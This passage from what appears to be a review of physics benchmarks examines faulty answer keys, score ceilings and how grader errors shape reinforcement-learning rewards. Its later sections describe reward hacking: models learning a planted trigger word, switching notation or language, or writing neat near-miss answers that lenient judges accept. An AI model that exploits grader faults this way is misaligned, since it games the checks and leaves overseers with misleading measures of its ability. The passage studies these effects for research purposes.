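| PHYBench | 100 questions, 56 of them reviewed | 13 (13%) | Physicists |
| PhysOlym-A | All 500 problems | 13.9% | A language-model judge |

The last row comes from Yang, who describes PhysOlym-A as an audited benchmark. He checked whether training and test problems overlapped, not whether the keys were right. He compared the problems' wording, then their meaning, and finally had a language model read the closest pairs. He found 134 near-copies of problems from six physics test sets in SciInstruct, a public training set. The wording check had missed all of them.

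A model that has trained on a test problem and its faulty key may reproduce the key's wrong answer and get credit for it, which can hide the fault.

The 13.9% in the table are reference solutions that Yang's judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't use because they were marking schemes or contained only a figure. Some other solutions just point to outside material. They were concentrated in one batch of 100 problems, where Sonnet's own answers scored 20%, compared with 31% to 42% in the other four batches.

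The judge seems inconsistent about which solutions it can use. Yang had Sonnet answer 59 Estonian olympiad problems in both Estonian and English, and graded both sets of answers against the same solutions. The judge marked five of the solutions as unusable when grading the Estonian set and none when grading the English set.

Sonnet got 18 of the 59 problems right in Estonian and only 8 in English. Yang attributes the difference to translation. If he is right, translating a question can make it a poor match for a correct answer key. A physicist who reads both languages could check this by comparing the two versions of the 13 problems that Sonnet solved only in Estonian.

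Error analyses can also count mistakes in the answer key as mistakes by the model. Yang had a physicist sort 100 of Sonnet's wrong or partly correct OlympiadBench answers into nine categories, such as calculation errors and missing physics. None of the categories was for a faulty key, so any errors in the keys would have been counted as Sonnet's. The physicist spent a median of 1.8 minutes on each answer, which is too short to solve most olympiad problems independently.

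### The highest attainable score

Suppose a share b of the keys is faulty and the grader makes no mistakes of its own. If a model answers a fraction p of the sound problems correctly and matches a fraction m of the faulty keys, then

observed score = (1 − b)p + bm

A model that always gives the correct answer has p = 1. If correct answers never match the faulty keys, m = 0 and its score is 1 − b. With 10% faulty keys, this model would score 90%. More attempts wouldn't help, because the grader would mark its answers to the same problems wrong every time.

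Faulty keys matter more as models improve, because they cause a growing share of the remaining rejections. The table assumes b = 10% and m = 0.

| Accuracy on sound problems | Observed score | Share of rejections caused by faulty keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 18% |
| 80% | 72% | 36% |
| 90% | 81% | 53% |
| 99% | 89% | 92% |

A researcher studying why the last model fails would mostly be studying the benchmark's mistakes.

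If no correct answer could match any of the 14 questionable OlympiadBench keys, the highest possible score on those 36 problems would be 61%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 58.7% on OlympiadBench in Qiu and colleagues' comparison. If that figure comes from the same 36 problems, R1 was already close to the maximum. But some of the 14 were only ambiguous, and a model can pass those if its answer follows the same reading as the key.

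On AtmosSci-Bench, removing the 19 flagged templates raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 60.0% to 78.3% and GPT-5.5's from 49.6% to 66.0%. These percentages imply that Gemini's calculated answers matched the key on only about 14% of the flagged problems.

When Gemini had to choose one of four options, it picked the keyed option on about 89% of the same flagged problems. The responses suggest this happened because models often calculated a value that wasn't among the options and then chose the nearest one. Multiple-choice questions can therefore hide a faulty key that an open question would expose.

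The rise to 78.3% may overstate how much the faults lowered Gemini's score, because removing the 19 templates could also have made the test easier. Both solvers contradicted the key on only nine of the 19. On the other ten, they disagreed with each other, which could mean that the problems were faulty or just hard. If only the nine were faulty, Gemini's score without them would be between 65% and 69%.

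### Accepting several values

The simplest remedy for an unstated convention is to store more than one answer, as AtmosCoder-Bench does, and accept a response that is close enough to any of them. This works only for conventions that the designer thought of. It can also lead the grader to accept contradictory answers when a problem asks for several quantities. Suppose a ball is moving upward at 5 m/s and the problem asks for its velocity and acceleration. The answers are 5 m/s and −9.8 m/s² if up is positive, or −5 m/s and 9.8 m/s² if down is positive. A grader that accepts either sign for each quantity would also accept 5 m/s and 9.8 m/s², which would mean that the ball speeds up as it rises. Storing a complete set of answers for each convention would prevent this.

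Accepting both signs can also let a real mistake pass. One AtmosCoder-Bench problem asks for the flow of water vapour near a cloud droplet. The answer in the key is negative because vapour moves from higher to lower concentration. When answering in prose, four of six model configurations gave the right magnitude but omitted the minus sign in all three runs, even though they had written the diffusion law with its minus sign. If the key had included both signs, all 12 of these answers would have passed.

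### Checking keys against models

Strong models can help find faulty keys with little effort. If several independently reach the same answer and it differs from the key, a person should look at the problem. AtmosCoder-Bench's designers found misprinted textbook answers this way while building the benchmark.

Models can make the same mistake. On an AtmosCoder-Bench problem about effective gravity, 27 of 48 runs returned the same wrong value, so a majority vote would have replaced a correct key with a wrong one. On another, about the density of saturated water vapour, 21 of 48 left out the same factor. An error in the key is harder to notice when the models make it too, because their answers match the key and nobody reviews the problem.

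Using models from different companies reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The four roles in the AtmosSci-Bench audit weren't fully independent, because GPT-5.4 served as both a reviewer and a solver.

A more mechanical check can catch keys with answers in the wrong order. When models failed a problem, AtmosCoder-Bench tested whether reordering a response's values, flipping their signs or changing their units would reproduce the key. If so, it treated the failure as a possible fault in the benchmark rather than the models. This check can't detect a key based on incorrect physics.

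### Having experts solve the problems

Experts can catch errors that models share, but they are expensive and make mistakes too. The students who tested PHYBench's problems produced 559 valid answer sheets for the published ones, about one per problem, with an average accuracy of 61.9%.

One student attempt per problem is a weak check on an answer key. Suppose 10 of every 100 keys are faulty and students match 62% of the sound ones. They would disagree with about 44 keys, only 10 of them faulty. Someone would have to investigate all 44 and could easily dismiss a real fault as another student error. If two students independently reached the same answer and it differed from the key, that would be much stronger evidence of a fault.

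AtmosCoder-Bench had an expert re-derive every answer before fixing the key. This is more thorough, but the expert was checking a calculation the models had already agreed on. Someone who has seen a solution is more likely to follow the same reasoning, including any mistake in it. It would be safer for the expert to solve the problem before looking at the key.

Even then, an expert may overlook an unstated convention, as the reviewers of the CritPt spin problem did. A reviewer from another area of physics might have been more likely to ask about it.

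## Graders used as training rewards

Graders that score models can also provide the rewards for training them. In reinforcement learning from graded answers, a model writes several answers to each problem, the grader marks each answer correct (reward 1) or incorrect (reward 0), and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. Most current methods compare each reward with the average for the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem when all its answers get the same reward.

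A grading error in a benchmark changes a score. In training it can change the model, because the model learns whatever the grader accepts.

### Random errors

Suppose the grader's mistakes are random, so that every correct answer has the same chance FR of rejection and every wrong answer the same chance FA of acceptance. A correct answer then earns 1 − FR on average and a wrong one earns FA. If the model is right with probability p,

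expected reward = p(1 − FR) + (1 − p)FA = FA + (1 − FA − FR)p

This is the formula for the observed score from the first section, rearranged. FA is the same for every answer, so it cancels when training subtracts the average. That leaves the true success rate p multiplied by 1 − FA − FR. As long as this factor is positive, a higher p still means a higher reward, so training moves the model in the right direction, but with a weaker signal. If the factor is zero, the reward doesn't depend on p and the model can't learn from it. If it is negative, the grader rewards wrong answers more often than correct ones.

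For a grader that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, the factor is 0.85. For a rule-based grader that rejects 70% of correct answers and accepts 1% of wrong ones, it is 0.29. Rule-based graders also reject many correct answers outside StudyBench. Gupta and Joshi cite tests on general-science questions in which such graders accepted only 35% to 58% of the correct answers.

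Rejecting correct answers does the most harm on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and writes 16 answers, a perfect grader will reward at least one of them 81% of the time. If the grader rejects 70% of correct answers (an FR of 70%), that falls to 39%. In the remaining 61% of cases, no answer is rewarded and all 16 attempts are wasted.

Researchers have tested the formula by deliberately adding errors to graders, almost always in mathematics or programming. The table lists some of the results Gupta and Joshi collected.

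| Task | Errors | Score after training | Score without the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Verdicts reversed on 40% of questions | 72.0 | 75.9 |
| Programming | Factor of 0.3, mostly false rejections | 16.0 | 20.8 |
| Programming | Factor of 0.3, mostly false acceptances | 14.6 | 20.8 |
| Mathematics | A rule-based grader's own false rejections | 51.8 | 54.5 |

In the first result, reversing 40% of the verdicts leaves a factor of only 0.2, yet Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 4.8% to 72.0%. When half of the verdicts were reversed in the same experiment, the model learned nothing, as the formula predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed, where the factor is 0.4 and learning should only have been slower. The two programming rows have the same factor but different scores, so false acceptances seem to do more harm than the formula implies.

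An improvement after training doesn't prove that the grader works. In one mathematics experiment, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why. One explanation is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could complete the rest for over half of them. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random rewards or got worse. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

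### Systematic errors

Grader errors are usually systematic. If the key is Q/(4πε₀r), a symbolic check that doesn't define k as 1/(4πε₀) rejects the equivalent answer kQ/r every time. A model trained with this grader can learn to avoid writing k.

Suppose a model gets 60% of such problems right and writes half of its correct answers with k. The grader gives it 30%. Training could double that score just by changing the notation, and anyone measuring progress with the same grader would conclude that the model had learned a lot of physics. In a mathematics experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a model whose grader rejected answers in English switched to Chinese.

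Changing the notation is harmless if the model has another correct form to use, but sometimes it has none. A rule that can only compare equations will reject "the force diverges" and most other ways of expressing that, so problems with such answers drop out of training.

When a grader accepts a wrong answer, the training reward does not penalize the error. The UGPhysics numeric rule, as printed, ignores powers of ten, so a model trained with it could stop converting kilometres to metres without losing any reward.

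It can also teach a mistake that was rare at the start. Take the pendulum that swings out to 30°, graded with a 5% tolerance. Suppose 40% of a model's attempts use the full formula correctly, 5% use the small-angle formula, which is 1.7% off, and the other 55% are badly wrong. The grader accepts 5 of every 60 wrong answers, so FA is 8.3% and the factor is high, at 0.92. All of those accepted wrong answers come from the small-angle formula. If training scales up all accepted answers equally, correct and small-angle answers stay in their original ratio of 8 to 1. The model then earns the full reward on every attempt, although 11% of its answers are wrong. FA has risen to 100%, because the only wrong answers left are ones that the grader accepts. If the grader had instead accepted wrong answers at random, at the same 8.3% rate, training would have led to 100% correct answers.

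The outcome is worse if the full formula's length causes an arithmetic error in one attempt in ten. The correct method then gets an average reward of 0.9 while the small-angle formula gets 1, so training gradually replaces the correct method with the wrong one.

Egashira and colleagues, whose work the survey covers, produced both outcomes on arithmetic problems by planting faults in a grader. When the grader accepted any answer containing a certain word, the model learned to write that word and its accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader. With a different trigger, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect. The model has to produce the trigger by chance before training can reinforce it, so a fault it never triggers does little damage.

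Some systematic grading faults are harmless. In a programming experiment, tests that accepted faulty programs raised the training reward by 8.4 points, but the model's accuracy on new problems barely changed.

Zhu and Kang replaced correct answer keys in a mathematics training set with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when they replaced 10% of the keys and by 9.8 points when they replaced all of them. A physics key that contains a common mistake, such as a missing factor of 2, would have much the same effect, since it rewards models for making that mistake.

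### Why StudyBench keeps the judge out of training

Chen and colleagues grade StudyBench answers first with rules and then with a language-model judge, but when a method trains on graded answers, the reward comes only from the rules. They say they do this to avoid reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting the grader's faults.

The formula for random errors would favour the opposite choice. The rules reject about 70% of correct answers, so their factor is roughly 0.3. The two-stage grader in the earlier example, with an FR of 3.5% and an FA of 4.0%, would have a factor of 0.93, about three times as large. The case for the rules therefore depends on the errors being systematic. A model can do little about a rule that rejects too much except change its notation, but it can exploit a judge that accepts too much. Some judges have accepted even empty answers from models in training.

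The cost of leaving out the judge may also be modest. In the mathematics studies that Gupta and Joshi review, better graders helped less than their accuracy would suggest:

- Replacing a rule-based grader with the much more accurate xVerify improved the trained model by 0.8 points.
- Sending the rules' rejections to a small judge added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% slower.
- Another two-stage grader added 2.3 points and took 25.7% more training time.

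In one of these experiments, a judge trained specifically for grading worked well at first, but around step 450 its rewards began to diverge from the true accuracy of the model being trained.

StudyBench's answers are harder for rules to match than most mathematics answers, so a judge might help more there. Chen and colleagues didn't train a model with the judge's verdicts, so their results don't show whether it would. They compared the rule-based reward with two rewards that need no answer key. One gives credit to an answer that agrees with the majority of the model's own answers, and the other gives the model credit for being confident. The table shows the share of sub-problems that Qwen3-8B solved at least once in eight attempts.

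| Reward | Textbook problems | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.4% | 56.4% |
| Rules and answer key | 38.8% | 57.0% |
| Agreement with the majority | 38.8% | 58.6% |
| Confidence | 38.2% | 58.2% |

On this evidence, the answer key added nothing, but the three methods also differed in their training data. The first used 1,420 textbook problems with answers, and the other two used 646 without. For the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the key did seem to help on olympiad problems. Training with it raised the score from 14.9% to 22.7%, two or three points more than the other rewards did. None of the three methods helped that model much with textbook problems.

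Reserving the judge for the reported scores gives some protection against a model that has learned to exploit the rules, but less than it appears to, because the judge checks only the answers that the rules reject. If a model has learned to get wrong answers past the rules, those answers would also pass in the final evaluation. Having the judge check a sample of the accepted answers would catch this.

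### Rewards for a well-presented wrong answer

A right-or-wrong reward treats a small slip and a blank page alike, so partial credit looks like an obvious improvement. Yang tested one version of it. He trained the same 8-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, twice on his 2,268 physics problems, with 16 answers per problem and 60 training steps. Only the reward differed. In one run an answer earned 1 if it matched the key and 0 if not. The other run added these amounts and capped the total at 1:

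- 0.10 for putting an answer in a box
- 0.15 if SymPy recognised every unit in the response
- 0.20 if the response contained a fraction that SymPy could read
- −0.25 if the answer broke conservation of energy or momentum by more than 5%, on problems that came with the data to check this

Yang describes the second item as a reward for dimensional consistency, but it doesn't compare the units with those in the answer key, so an answer of 42 kg for a force would earn the reward. None of the three bonuses depends on whether the physics is right.

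Because of the cap, the bonuses barely change the rewards for correct answers and mostly rank the wrong ones. In Yang's example, the correct answer is 19.6 N, and four of eight responses get it right. The "push" in the table is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. It determines how strongly training encourages or discourages each response.

| Response | Reward with bonuses | Push, right-or-wrong | Push, with bonuses |
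|---|---|---|---|
| 19.6 (four responses) | 1.00 | +1.00 | +0.96 |
| 42.0, with units and a fraction | 0.45 | −1.00 | −0.45 |
| 42.0, with a fraction only | 0.30 | −1.00 | −0.83 |
| 19.8, with units only | 0.25 | −1.00 | −0.96 |
| No final answer | 0 | −1.00 | −1.59 |

(The last column follows from the rewards, and Yang prints slightly different values.) The answer 19.8 falls just outside the 1% tolerance, but training discourages it more than twice as strongly as an answer more than double the correct force.

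The bonuses matter most when every response is wrong, because a right-or-wrong reward then has no effect but the bonuses still push the model towards boxes, units and fractions. Models often get every response wrong on hard problems. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all 16 responses are wrong in 44% of cases.

Yang also argues on theoretical grounds that right-or-wrong rewards give the advantages used in training the largest possible variance, which is 1. This proves little, because dividing by the standard deviation gives any reward a variance of 1.

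The right-or-wrong reward did better on three of the four benchmarks with open-ended answers, as graded by Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Benchmark | Before training | Right-or-wrong | With bonuses | Lead of right-or-wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysReason | 23.9% | 32.2% | 23.3% | 8.9 |
| PhysOlym-A | 8.0% | 25.6% | 19.2% | 6.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 39.3% | 45.4% | 40.5% | 4.9 |
| PhysUniBench | 35.3% | 37.0% | 37.7% | −0.7 |

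On multiple-choice questions the two were within 0.6 points of each other.

The largest lead, 8.9 points on PhysReason, is the least reliable. Yang repeated the right-or-wrong training with two other random seeds, and the three models scored 32.2%, 43.1% and 43.4% on that benchmark. Chance alone can therefore change the score by 11 points, which is more than the lead, and Yang trained only one model with the bonuses. On PhysOlym-A and OlympiadBench, the three models scored within about 3 points of each other, so the leads there are more convincing.

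The PhysReason result also depends on the judge. When Qwen3-32B graded the same responses, the model trained with bonuses scored higher, 53.5% to 51.9%, and its lead on PhysUniBench grew from 0.7 points to 3.6. Yang suggests that the bonuses taught the model to write neatly formatted, nearly correct answers, which a lenient judge accepts. That's plausible, but leniency towards neat formatting can't fully explain the higher scores, because the switch of judge raised this model's PhysReason score by 30 points and raised the score of Qwen3-VL-32B, which never trained on the bonuses, by 37.

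Yang didn't test the bonuses separately, so the harm could come from just one of them. He estimates that a run costs about $120, so repeating the comparison with more seeds would be fairly cheap.

### Partial credit for correct physics

Yang's experiment is evidence against giving partial credit for presentation. Several recent studies have used other kinds of partial credit, which depend on whether some of the physics is right.

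The simplest form of partial credit is to reward each correct part. *P1-VL* (2026), which trains models on olympiad problems with diagrams, sets the reward to the fraction of a problem's answers that match the key. Yang's grader gives a reward only if every part is right. If a problem has three parts and the model gets each one right 20% of the time, independently, it gets all three right in 0.8% of attempts. Under Yang's rule, 88% of groups of 16 attempts would then earn no reward, while under the *P1-VL* rule almost every group would earn some. The risk is that a model learns to focus on the easy parts, though it would still have to answer them correctly. Unlike StudyBench, *P1-VL* combines SymPy and other rules with an xVerify-type judge.

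*Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) adds two rewards to the usual one for the answer, one for choosing the right physical law and one for a consistent derivation. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the answer and consistency rewards together scored 24.2 on difficult problems, compared with 17.6 for the answer and law rewards. On statistical mechanics, the answer and law rewards did better, scoring 28.2 compared with 25.4. A plausible explanation is that long derivations offer more chances for error, while other problems are easy once the solver has picked the right law. Both combinations beat all the other methods in the paper. The ablation always included at least one of the extra rewards, so it shows how they differ more clearly than how much they add to an answer reward alone.

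*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) compares two rewards for training a model to write programs that solve differential equations, such as those for heat flow or waves. The first reward only checked that the program was valid. The second multiplied that check by a score for how close the program's output came to a hidden reference solution. A 7-billion-parameter model produced more accurate solutions when trained with the second reward, both on the eight kinds of equation in its training and on ten new ones. This shows that rewarding accuracy helps. Neither reward used a pass mark, such as an error below 1%, so the comparison doesn't show whether a sliding scale works better than a pass mark.

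*VERIFY-RL* (2026) trained models on calculus with a SymPy check. Adding rewards for naming the right rule, using the solutions of simpler sub-problems and completing steps made little difference, improving the result by 1.0 point in total.

The choice between rules and a judge seems to depend on the type of answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained models with each kind of grader and tested them on physics as well as mathematics. A strong judge mattered much more when the training answers were hard to verify. The paper suggests that it mattered less on a set of competition problems because many of their answers are plain numbers. For physics, that would mean using rules for numerical problems with stated units and a judge, despite its risks, for answers that are equations or phrases.

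None of these studies uses a reward like the EED score, which gives a wrong formula partial credit for resembling the key. EED would avoid one fault in Yang's bonuses, because it gives nothing for a blank answer or an unrelated formula, however neat. It would also always score a wrong answer below a correct one. But when the correct kinetic energy is (γ − 1)mc², EED scores (γ + 1)mc² far above ½mv². A model that hadn't yet found the correct formula would therefore learn to prefer (γ + 1)mc², which is wrong even for a particle at rest.
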